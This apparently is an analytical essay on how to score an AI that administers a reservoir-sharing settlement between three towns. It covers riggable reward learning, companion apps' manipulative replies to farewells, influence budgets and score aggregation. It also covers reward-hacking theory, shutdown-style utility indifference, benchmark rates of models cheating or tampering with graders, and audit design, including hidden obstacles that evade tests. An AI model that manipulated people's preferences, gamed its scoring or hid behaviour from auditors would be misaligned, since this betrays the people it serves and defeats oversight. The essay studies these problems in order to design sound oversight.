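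A scorer who rewards the AI based on each year's reaffirmation vote is adding up ratings in the same way. The AI might lose the first vote because residents resent its campaigning, then win the next seven because the campaign changed what they want.

The scorer could instead judge every year by what the parties wanted at the start. This protects Bob if the AI first meets him before he has seen any conspiracy theories. But if he already believes in them, the AI scores best by supplying him with more and drawing him back in if he loses interest. Asking him each year what he wants may not help, since a convinced Bob will ask for more. In the reservoir case, a scorer who counted only the founders' wishes would reward the AI for talking their grandchildren out of leaving.

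Scoring an AI by people's initial preferences can reward it for changing them in ways they will hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition urges him to become a poet and remain one, even though, once he is a poet, he rates every further step at −10.

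Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could pursue when preferences change, and find a fault in each.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation can pay even in a single step |
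| Initial reward | The person at the start | Old preferences get locked in, or the person ends up miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI cannot improve on that course, and some influence still pays |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how preferences develop | Often the AI may do nothing at all |
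| Myopic reward | The person at the next moment only | Some influence pays at once, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and some influence still pays |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that could come about, each of whom must do at least as well as under inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

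An AI with the myopic objective cares only about the next vote, so it has no reason to spend ten years reshaping opinion. This appeals to a scorer, but the AI could still use influence that works immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts a user today but makes them trust the recommendations less tomorrow. An AI that planned further ahead would avoid it. Similarly, a myopic AI might frighten residents with a false story about the neighboring district's water and ignore the trust it would lose when they found out.

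These results come from small invented examples, which prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI knows everybody's preferences and how they change. A real scorer would have to estimate both, which makes the problem harder in practice.

### Rigging what the vote decides

Another approach is to change how the AI learns its goal, so that it gains nothing by influencing the answer. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn what their reward is while already pursuing it. They call the learning process *unriggable* if nothing the agent does can shift the answer it should expect on average, and *uninfluenceable* if the answer depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not alter. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable,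 but the reverse isn't true.

Their running example is a child who will follow whatever career advice a parent gives. Becoming a banker is worth 10 to a child who should be a banker, while becoming a doctor is worth only 1 to a child who should be a doctor. If the parents always agree, the child can only find out what they think, so the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent's answer is decided by a separate coin toss, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. The process is then unriggable, although the child's choice of parent still determines the career whenever the two would disagree. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable.

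A reaffirmation vote is riggable if it determines what the AI is rewarded for and the AI can campaign. Suppose the AI earns points for keeping the settlement going after a yes vote, or for winding it up in good order after a no vote. It expects to earn 10 points in the first case and 1 in the second. The towns have a 40 percent chance of voting yes. A campaign would raise this to 80 percent, but the AI would lose 2 points for campaigning, whatever the result.

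$$\text{No campaign: } 0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 1 = 4.6$$

$$\text{Campaign: } 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 1 - 2 = 6.2$$

The AI campaigns, although this leaves it 2 points worse off at either task. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses a course that is certain to be worse by every reward function it might learn. They also prove that for any riggable process, some relabeling of the rewards leads the agent to choose such a course.

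A riggable agent may also avoid asking the question. In one of the simulations, both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent learned not to ask either. It went straight for the banker's money and scored 4.9 points by its own calculation, which still gave the two careers equal probability. By the correct reward function it earned −0.1. An AI that expected the towns to vote no would have a similar reason to postpone the vote and carry on as if the answer were unknown.

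An AI can abuse a vote even if it can't change the chance of a yes. Suppose it may choose whether the councils or the residents vote, and as far as it knows, both groups are equally likely to say yes. The vote is then unriggable, but the AI can still consult whichever group is more convenient. When Armstrong and colleagues simulated an equivalent choice between asking a mother and asking a father, the agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected to earn 5.2 points, but if the mother's answer was the correct one, it earned only 2.45.

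Armstrong and colleagues propose making a process uninfluenceable by basing the AI's reward on a counterfactual. An AI that must maximize whatever reward somebody writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. If it must instead maximize what somebody *would have* written if nobody had turned it on, it gains nothing by forging the note. In the reservoir case, the AI's score would depend on how the towns would have voted if it had never communicated with them.

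That solution has a drawback. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs, but a reaffirmation vote is valuable because people can use it to change course. The authority could let the towns' real vote decide whether the settlement continues, and calculate the AI's points from an estimate of the counterfactual vote. The AI would then have no reason to campaign unless it could also sway the estimate.

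### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Some AI systems already try to change people's minds about leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied apps that offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. Across three sets of conversations, users said goodbye in between 11 and 23 percent, and did so more often in longer conversations. The apps make money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so a farewell is a sign that they may be about to lose revenue.

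De Freitas and colleagues audited six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Two coders judged whether each of the 1,200 replies to these goodbyes was emotionally manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. Of the 1,000 replies from the other five apps, 37.4 percent were manipulative, ranging from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. Flourish's result suggests that developers can avoid such replies, but one app is weak evidence about why the others produce them.

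In the first experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Average further time | Average further messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
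| Claims to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Role-plays holding the user back | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

Statistical analysis pointed to curiosity as a reason people stayed longer when the chatbot hinted at something more, and anger helped explain the extra messages under all five tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which a participant had replied to a manipulative message. In about 75 percent of them, the participant said again that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite to the chatbot. In a second experiment, the hint worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

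The hint, the most effective tactic, was also among the least likely to cause complaints. In the last experiment, people read one of the replies and rated how they would respond. The role-played restraint made them much more inclined to stop using the app and to criticize it. The hint did neither, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. An authority that relied on complaints to detect manipulation would probably miss it.

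The study shows that an AI can lengthen a relationship without making it any more enjoyable, and a duration score would count the extra time in full. It measures delays of seconds or minutes among people who had just met a chatbot, so it does not show that an AI can make a town attached to its water settlement. Still, as a precaution, when one of the three towns gives notice, an official should handle the reply, and the AI should not contact the town about its decision.

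Some evidence points to more lasting influence. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites one experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy, and another in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, for at least two months. The second result is the reverse of Bob's story, and most people would presumably welcome it, but a scorer who penalized every change of mind would penalize it too.

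### Budgets for influence

If some influence is unavoidable or even welcome, the scorer can limit how much of it there is. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose an influence budget. They compare a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$, and measure the distance between them at each time $t$:

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big).$$

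The AI must keep the sum of these distances within a budget $B$, and no single distance may exceed a cap $\delta_{\max}$.

Suppose $\theta_t$ is the percentage of residents who want to stay, and it would remain at 48 without the AI. If one persuasive newsletter permanently raises it to 52, the distance is 4 points every year, which uses up a budget of 20 in five years even if the AI writes nothing more. The AI then has a reason to talk residents back down to 48, which is offsetting again. Counting each shift only once, as the stepwise baseline does, removes that reason.

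Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast preferences change, but the formula limits how far preferences may be from the baseline at any moment. With a cap of 5, the AI could still move support by 4 points overnight. To slow the change, the scorer would have to limit how much that distance can grow from one year to the next.

Even a small budget can decide a close vote, since 4 points turn a 48 percent minority into a 52 percent majority. The scorer should compare the AI's estimated influence with the margin of victory. If 54 percent vote to stay and the AI added 6 of those points, the vote should earn no credit. If 70 percent vote to stay, the same 6 points don't change the result.

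Kanwal and Tran leave the budget, the cap, the distance measure and the baseline for others to choose. They suggest that the baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings, but that an AI tutor might be better compared with a human tutor. Similarly, the authority could compare its AI with an ordinary human mediator, who also tries to persuade people. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is insufficient where people's existing preferences involve serious harm, such as discrimination or violence. If the towns had been fighting over the reservoir for decades, a strict budget would keep the AI from easing their hostility.

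### Comparing people the AI has not reached

The most direct way to estimate a baseline is to keep some people out of the AI's reach. The authority could randomly choose households to receive a plain leaflet instead of the AI's newsletter, then survey both groups. In a study that Kanwal and Tran describe, researchers instead had randomly chosen Facebook users deactivate their accounts before the 2018 US election. Those users followed the news less, became less polarized and reported greater well-being. An experiment like that measures the effect of leaving a system, and people who leave may differ from how they would have been if they had never used it.

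Small towns may have too few people for a precise comparison. With 400 people in each group and opinion evenly divided, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 percentage points, so the survey could easily miss a 4-point shift. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take more than 2,100 people in each group.

Residents also talk to one another. If the AI persuades one household, and that household persuades neighbors in the comparison group, the measured difference between the groups understates the AI's influence. An AI could exploit this by spreading its message through local radio or the school, so that both groups change equally and the difference stays near zero. Comparing whole towns would help, especially if the AI cannot reach some of them. But there would be far fewer towns than households, and the towns would differ in many other ways.

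### Acceptance that a power has produced

Political philosophers face the same difficulty with governments whose subjects approve of them. Williams's critical theory principle, from *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), is that people's acceptance of a justification for power does not count if the power itself produced the acceptance. According to *The Basic Legitimation Demand* (2015), Williams thought a complaint alone does not prove a government owes its subjects a justification, because anybody with a grievance can complain. The absence of complaints proves nothing either, because people can be "drilled by coercive power into accepting its exercise".

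Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, explains that Williams identified such cases by asking whether the ruled would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to force. Newey traces this question to a test in Williams's earlier book *Truth and Truthfulness*. The test is roughly whether people would keep a belief once they understood how they had come to hold it.

The principle concerns coercive power, so applying it to an AI that only writes newsletters is an extension, but it fits a scored agent well in one respect. Under it, manufactured acceptance cannot justify an arrangement, but does not imply that the arrangement is bad. A scorer who followed it would therefore give no credit for support that the AI had produced, but would not deduct points or end the settlement. This restraint seems right given an objection that Aytac (2022) raises in *Political Realism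 and Epistemic Constraints*. Aytac argues that the principle tests whether people would accept a justification on reflection, not whether anyone dominates them. Residents might hold a view only because the AI taught it to them and still be free of domination.

The scorer can test Williams's question with an experiment. Before a survey, an independent examiner could tell a random half of the residents what the AI had published, what it had left out and how many points it would earn if they stayed. If 70 percent of the uninformed residents favor the settlement but only 45 percent of the informed ones do, much of the support depends on residents not knowing about the AI's role. The farewell research gives some reason to expect disclosure to matter. According to a summary in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), curiosity was less likely to make people stay when they perceived a manipulative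 intent.

But disclosure introduces its own bias. An opinion can be correct even if the person who taught it had something to gain, and some residents may reject good arguments out of annoyance. Others may have believed something for so long that learning where the belief came from no longer affects them. The examiner should give residents the best arguments on both sides along with the history, and treat a change in support as a reason to investigate.

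### A peace that people first resented

Suppose the three towns fought over the reservoir before they signed a settlement that only 30 percent of residents approved of in its first year. Fifteen years later, 70 percent approve. The original residents' children have grown up with reliable water and friends in the other towns, and they think their parents were wrong to resent the peace. Hume's conquered people also came to consent sincerely, but these residents have a better reason than habit. A scorer who judged the settlement only by its founders' wishes would never give it credit for the later approval.

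There are general arguments against freezing preferences. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change people in ways they cannot fully understand beforehand, so anchoring people to their present values may keep them from such experiences. The model by Tomašev and colleagues shows another cost. In each period, people's values move toward what suits their circumstances, at rate $w$. They also move toward an AI assistant's record of their past values, at rate $\alpha$, and the AI updates that record at rate $\lambda$. If circumstances change steadily by $v$ per period, and we ignore social influence and random variation, the equations imply that people's values settle at a distance behind their circumstances of

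$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

Without the AI the distance would be $v/w$, so an AI with $\alpha = \lambda$ doubles it. In a valley that is slowly drying out, an AI that faithfully served what residents used to want could make them slower to realize that the old water shares no longer work. The model is not fitted to data and assumes that everybody uses an assistant, but it shows that respecting people's past preferences is also a form of influence.

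This peace is hard to tell apart from a successful campaign of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues show that keeping all the numbers in an example like Bob's and changing only the story can reverse the verdict on whether the influence was good. The new story could, for instance, be about a child who hates the first piano lessons and loves all the later ones. Weighting a person's past, present and future values, as the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes, does not help either. If the founders rated the peace at −10, their children rate it at 20 and both count equally, the average is 5. It would also be 5 if the AI had brainwashed the children into rating it at 20. The most cautious of the eight objectives, ParetoUD, would have forbidden the peace, because the founders preferred no settlement.

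A scorer therefore needs evidence about how the change happened. The most useful distinction may be between what the settlement did and what the AI said about it. Suppose that researchers could follow three groups of similar towns, with these invented results:

| Group | Approval in year 1 | Approval in year 15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Settlement and AI newsletter | 30% | 70% |
| Settlement without the newsletter | 30% | 62% |
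| No settlement, but residents gave an opinion on the idea | 30% | 33% |

Living under the settlement accounts for 29 points of the increase and the newsletter for 8. This split helps define $s^*$, which should remove the AI's messages but keep the effects of a settlement that the AI helped to create. A majority of 62 percent would approve without the newsletter, so the settlement should get credit. The calculation uses the same idea as path-specific objectives, which count some routes from an action to a result and exclude others. An AI could evade this calculation by writing its messages into the settlement, perhaps as a compulsory school course on the benefits of sharing water.

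Accuracy is another clue. Kanwal and Tran propose that an AI should not increase the factual errors that shape people's preferences. Residents who now know how much water the reservoir holds and how much the other towns draw have probably learned something, while residents who wrongly believe that the district's water is poisonous have been misled. But an AI can also mislead people using only true statements, for example by reporting every burst pipe in the neighboring district and none at home. The constraint also doesn't cover moral disagreement, and moral views may be what changed between the founders and their children.

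Kanwal and Tran would also ask whether people end up endorsing the whole course of events. On its own, this test has the same flaw as the final reward, since Bob the conspiracy theorist endorses his own conversion. People's endorsement would be more convincing if they still gave it after hearing the other side from someone the AI had not chosen, and if those who changed their minds again could act on it.

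The parties could also say in advance what kinds of influence they would accept. The founders might welcome school exchanges and published meter readings but rule out private messages to wavering councillors. Carroll and colleagues note that their model has no direct way to express such preferences about how preferences change, and suggest adding one. An auditor could check the AI's methods against a list of acceptable ones, but the list would also let the founders restrict how their grandchildren may be persuaded.

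None of these clues gives a numerical measure of how legitimate a change of mind was. The hardest case is an AI that tells only the truth, skillfully chooses which truths to tell, and wins approval that lasts after the parties learn how it influenced them. Comparison groups are the best remaining way to estimate the AI's effect, but they require people who have not been talking to an AI about the same question.

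## Combining the tests into one score

Each of these tests gives the regional authority a separate number. If the authority wants to reward its AI, it has to combine these numbers, and how it does so can matter as much as the tests.

Suppose that every year in force gets three marks between 0 and 1, for openness ($x_1$), renegotiation ($x_2$) and reaffirmation ($x_3$). The last leaves out any support that the AI produced. The credit for the year, $q_t$, can be the average, the product or the minimum of the three:

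$$q_t = \frac{x_1+x_2+x_3}{3}, \qquad q_t = x_1x_2x_3, \qquad q_t = \min(x_1,x_2,x_3).$$

Suppose each of the three reservoir settlements gets marks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 every year, except that Settlement B's openness mark falls to 0.1 from year 4, when the unanimous-consent rule begins. B also loses one point for the rule change. These numbers are invented.

| Rule | A: ten years, exit open | B: ten years, exit closed from year 4 | C: five years, then a town leaves |
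| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain duration score | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Average | 8.67 | 5.80 | 4.33 |
| Minimum | 8.00 | 2.10 | 4.00 |
| Product | 6.48 | 1.45 | 3.24 |

All three new rules put A well ahead of B. But the average also puts B ahead of C, so it scores a settlement that no town could leave by its own decision for seven years above one that a town left with proper notice.

### How an average hides a failed test

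After the rule change, each year of B still earns $(0.1+0.8+0.9)/3 = 0.6$ under the average. Openness has nearly vanished, but the other two marks go on earning points as if nothing had happened. The effect on the AI's incentives shows up in the earlier example, where each town has a 10 percent chance a year of wanting to leave. These are the expected points from years 4 to 10, with the one-point penalty already subtracted from the last row:

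| What the AI does at the start of year 4 | Average | Product | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Halves each town's chance of wanting out | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Gets the unanimous-consent rule | 3.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

Averaging the test scores rewards closing the exit almost as much as improving the terms. Over a fifty-year scoring period it rewards closing the exit far more, with about 26 points compared to about 5 for better terms. Multiplying the scores works much better, but over fifty years the AI still gets about 2.3 points for closing the exit and 1.7 for doing nothing, because a credit of 0.072 a year eventually adds up to more than the penalty. Setting openness to zero once a town has lost a right to leave, as proposed earlier, removes that gain.

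Language models have learned to exploit averages of this kind. Developers often train a model by having a second model check its answers against a list of criteria and add up the points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that a small model trained this way on medical questions rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the type of criteria used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians had written and that the training had not used. When told "My baby has a fever," it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. The incentive was measurable before any training, since adding the name of one more relevant item to an answer raised the reward by 7.3 points and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

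When the researchers grouped the same criteria and counted a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, the physicians' score recovered to 34.9. Shortening the answers by 42 percent left the score at 27.1, so length alone does not explain the drop. But the evidence for all-or-nothing scoring is weaker than the evidence against adding up isolated criteria. Having a judge read the whole list and give one overall mark worked about as well as grouping the criteria, and partial credit within groups worked no worse than strict grouping. Adding up isolated criteria did no harm in writing tasks.

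The United Nations changed its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income, for a similar reason. In 2010 it replaced the average of the three with their geometric mean because an average treats them as perfect substitutes, according to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*. The geometric mean of three marks is the cube root of their product. It is too lenient for the settlements, since a closed year in B would get 0.42 instead of 0.07. B would then score 4.51 and still be slightly ahead of C.

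### What a product costs

A product magnifies measurement errors. If each mark in an ordinary year has a typical error of 0.1 and the errors are independent, the error is about 7 percent of the value for the average and about 20 percent for the product. Outright mistakes do more harm. If each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly returning zero, perhaps because an official lost the ballots, the product gives a score of zero to 14 percent of good years, while the average falls by only 5 percent overall. A product also shrinks as the scorer adds tests, so ten tests with marks of 0.9 give 0.35.

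Using the lowest mark as the score is easier to explain to a town council, but it biases the score downward. If all three true marks are 0.8 and each has the same error as before, the lowest measured mark will average about 0.72. This method also gives the AI no reason to improve any mark except the lowest.

Harsh rules also bring back the problem that an agent learns little when all its attempts earn the same reward. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all its criteria into a single all-or-nothing group, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets compared during training.

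A hybrid avoids some of these problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a weighted sum that counts only once a response passes the essential criteria. If the authority required openness of at least 0.5 and then took the average, A would score 8.67, B 1.60 and C 4.33, and closing the exit would never raise the score, however long the scoring period. The authority would have to choose the thresholds carefully. The paper's rule gives a score of zero if two or more essential criteria get less than full marks, so if all three tests were essential, even Settlement A would score zero. As with any gate, the AI could also let openness fall from 0.9 to 0.5 with only a modest drop in its score.

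Even with equal weights, a test whose marks vary more has more influence on the average. If renegotiation marks only range from 0.75 to 0.85 while openness ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, openness can move the average eight times as far. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied this effect in criteria that a language model had marked. They tried to remove it by using the correct answers to stretch the marks until meeting any criterion was worth the same. The share of groups that the score ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent, partly because stretching a narrow range also stretches its noise. Pass-or-fail marks did worst, at 31.4 percent, because they produced so many ties.

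Fan and colleagues got better results by capping how far any one criterion can separate two candidates. For settlements, a cap would limit the effect of a single bad measurement, but it would also reduce the marks a town loses when it really is trapped. It seems best to cap the ordinary marks and keep a separate gate for exit, which the authority should trigger only after someone has confirmed that the exit is closed.

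### Paying for the years after a free exit

C earns half as much as A under every rule in the first table, even though the town that left was free to go. Under the product, the AI loses 3.24 points when that town leaves, so it still has a reason to talk the town into staying or to find an obstacle that the tests don't detect.

One repair is to keep paying after a free exit. If a settlement ends after year $k$ of a scoring period of $T$ years because a party freely left, the scorer credits the missing years at $\bar q$, the average rate up to then:

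$$q_1 + \dots + q_k + (T-k)\,\bar q = T\bar q.$$

C now scores 3.24 points for its five years and 3.24 for the five years after it ended. The total of 6.48 equals A's, so the AI no longer loses points when the town leaves.

The repair resembles *utility indifference*, Stuart Armstrong's proposal for AI systems that people may need to shut down. An AI that expects more reward from staying on has a reason to prevent its shutdown. The designer can remove that reason by giving the AI, if it is shut down, the reward it would have expected from continuing. In the reservoir case, the town's departure corresponds to the shutdown.

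Crediting missing years at the past rate instead of the expected rate can give the AI a motive to encourage a town to leave. Suppose that after year 5 of a settlement like A, the AI foresees a long drought that will cut the yearly credit to 0.4. If every town stays, the AI can expect $3.24 + 5 \times 0.4 = 5.24$ points. If a town leaves at once, the repair gives the AI 6.48 points. The AI would gain 1.24 points by encouraging a town to leave just before the others need its cooperation most. Crediting the missing years at the expected rate of 0.4 would remove that motive, since the AI would get 5.24 points either way. But someone other than the AI would have to forecast the quality of a settlement that no longer exists.

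A more basic problem is that $T\bar q$ does not depend on how long the settlement lasted. A settlement that ends after one good year gets the same score as one that supplies three towns for a decade, so the AI has no reason to design something that could survive a change of council or a dry summer. Let $r$ be the credit for a year in force and $e$ the credit for a year after a free exit. The AI gains $r - e$ if the towns stay together for one more year. This difference rewards it both for building something durable and for holding people in, so no choice of $e$ can increase the reward for durability without also increasing the reward for holding people in.

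Partial credit is a compromise. If $e$ is half the earlier rate, C scores 4.86, and the AI would gain by encouraging an exit only if it expected the yearly credit to fall below 0.324. Limiting when the AI can act may separate the two motives better. If it drafts the settlement and then hands everything to a human secretary, it can earn credit for later years only by writing a good founding text, and it cannot obstruct a town that wants to leave in year 6. The authority could then reward duration more generously, provided it checked the text for traps.

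The credit also needs two conditions. An exit should not count as free if the AI drove the town out, and the credit should stop when the same towns sign a new settlement with the same AI, because the AI could otherwise collect points for both settlements at once. An AI that is indifferent to exits has no reason to keep the exit procedure working, just as an AI with utility indifference has no reason to keep its off switch working, so the openness mark and the penalty for rule changes have to provide that reason.

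### Whether any score is safe to maximize

Each repair so far has left some way to gain points without serving the towns. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that this is close to unavoidable. They compare a proxy reward with the true reward over a set of *policies*, which are complete rules for how the agent behaves. The pair is *hackable* if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

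In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is safe, because a worse set of clean rooms never scores higher than a better one. Rewarding it for the attic alone is unsafe, because cleaning only the attic then scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, although two clean rooms are better than one.

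The reservoir case works the same way. Let the true value be the expected number of years before some town first wants to leave. From year 4 on, that is 2.4 if the AI does nothing or closes the exit, and 4.0 if it improves the terms. The plain duration score is hackable on these three options because it ranks closing the exit above improving the terms. The product never reverses the true order of any two of them. But the product would be hackable too if the AI had a fourth option, an obstacle to leaving that works as well as the unanimous-consent rule and that the openness test doesn't detect. This option would score about 4.5 points under the product, against 2.6 for better terms.

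The main theorem covers large sets of policies, such as all the ways of choosing actions at random. On such a set, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. For example, a modest improvement in terms might be truly worth 3.0 but earn 1.7 points because the tests undervalue it. The product still ranks the honest options correctly, since the larger improvement earns 2.6 and doing nothing earns 1.6. But if an AI randomizes, making the larger improvement one time in five and otherwise doing nothing, it earns more on average than it would with the modest improvement, 1.8 points against 1.7, and the result is worth less, 2.72 against 3.0.

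Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy always exists if the agent is restricted to a finite list of policies, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later added a minor condition that their proof needed. The 2026 paper also extends the theory to agents that plan with an inaccurate model of the world. For these agents, exploitation is again essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, and even a finite list brings no general guarantee, but the paper derives a planning horizon within which the agent can avoid large errors. This matters for any authority that scores its AI with simulated councils, because an error in how the councils behave can reverse a ranking even if the scoring rule is perfect.

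Under this strict definition, one reversed pair makes a score hackable even if no agent would ever come across it. Skalse and colleagues themselves call the definition arguably too strict. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a definition that starts from a reference policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and it is hackable only if the agent that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition for one of its results and proves that the repaired reward it constructs is safe in this sense. For the three towns, the reference could be an ordinary human mediator. An authority might reasonably accept a flawed score if an AI that maximized it still served the towns at least as well as the mediator would.

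Restricting what the AI can do may help more than refining the score. Wang and Huang argue that the number of things worth checking grows with the number of pairs of tools an agent has, because tools can interact. If every pair matters, there are at least 55 things worth checking for an AI with 10 tools and at least 210 for an AI with 20. An authority that ran three checks per tool would cover at most 55 percent of them for the first AI and 29 percent for the second. Real tools surely interact less, but an AI that only drafts text is easier to score than one that also sends the bills, reads the meters and answers the mail.

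### How often current agents cheat

Agents do not always exploit a hackable score, so how often they do has to be measured. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI safety tests, which includes a benchmark for reward hacking across 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 percent, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1 percent of the time. At the high end, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

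The gap between models is encouraging because it suggests that cheating does not inevitably come with capability. But even an agent that took each independent opportunity to cheat with a probability of 0.8 percent would have a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At 4.1 percent, the chance would be over 98 percent. Gray Swan's scenarios are designed to tempt the model, so a settlement would presumably offer fewer opportunities to cheat per day of work. However, an AI that runs a settlement for ten years makes a great many decisions, and a single decision to close the exit may be enough to keep it closed.

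AI agents that cheat often explain the cheating in their reasoning. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 leading models tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with a function used for grading. In 72 percent of cheating episodes, the model wrote out a rationale for what it was doing. MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI, quotes this figure in its review *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) and adds that models sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even while referring to it. An auditor who can read the AI's reasoning therefore has useful evidence, at least while models still write such things down.

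Rules against gaming can also misfire. Lei and Lei (2026), in *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena*, audited AITRAP, a platform where 22 AI agents earn credits by adding steps to one another's chains of reasoning. The first agent to continue certain steps can earn a bonus of 180 credits. To stop agents from collecting it by continuing their own steps, the platform requires that the agent did not create the step and that nobody has continued it before. An agent that continues its own step gets no bonus, as intended. But a different agent that later builds on the same step gets no bonus either, because its continuation is no longer the first.

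Lei and Lei suggest rewarding the first continuation by *somebody else*, which would block the abuse without the side effect. A settlement could have the same problem. Suppose that, to stop the AI from renewing the settlement on the towns' behalf, a scorer credited only the first renewal in each term, and only if the AI had not prompted it. An improper renewal in January would then rule out credit for a genuine vote in June, and the AI would gain nothing more by serving the towns well for the rest of the term. The scorer should ignore the improper renewal and credit the first vote that the towns call themselves.

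The audit covers nine days on one platform, and its first author created that platform and made the self-continued steps it uses as examples. It is good evidence of how the rule works and much weaker evidence of how agents respond to it. It also found that the platform had announced a tenfold reward for deep continuations, but the code typically awarded 2.85 times the base amount. A few steps met every known condition for the bonus but did not receive it. An authority should therefore have someone test its scoring program against the published rule, since the towns and the AI may otherwise be responding to different incentives.

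### Who measures, and when

An AI that expects a full examination every year has little to gain from a hidden obstacle, but full examinations are expensive. Random audits are cheaper, but to deter the AI, the penalty must rise as the chance of an audit falls. Under the product, the obstacle that the openness test misses was worth about 3 points more than leaving the exit open. If the authority examines one settlement in four and always finds the obstacle, the penalty must exceed about 12 points to deter the AI. That is more than any settlement can earn in ten years, so the AI would have to forfeit points from its other settlements too. If the authority examined half of the settlements, a penalty of 6 points would be enough.

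The auditor should choose at random from all settlements, not just those with surprising scores. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, first looked for cheating by OpenAI's o3 model on one set of tasks by inspecting runs with unusually high scores. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports that checking every run in the affected groups of tasks turned up far more examples, because many attempts to cheat had failed. Similarly, an AI's attempt to close an exit would not affect the settlement's score if the AI was outvoted, but it would be good evidence of what the AI will do next time.

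If the AI runs the settlement's correspondence, the unannounced test dates suggested earlier will be hard to keep secret, because the AI will see the examiner's requests for documents. The authority could make these requests look routine by collecting the same records every month and scoring only a few of them.

The data should come from people who do not depend on the result. Gray Swan (2026) says it funds its public evaluations itself, keeps editorial control and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy. But it also does private work for AI developers and built 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's models still ranked among the worst on cheating and on resistance to hidden malicious instructions, which is somewhat reassuring. The examiner should also store the raw data immediately. In the AITRAP audit, the auditors recorded the figures for four of the ten measurements without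 saving the platform's responses. The platform reports only its current state, so nobody can check those figures now.

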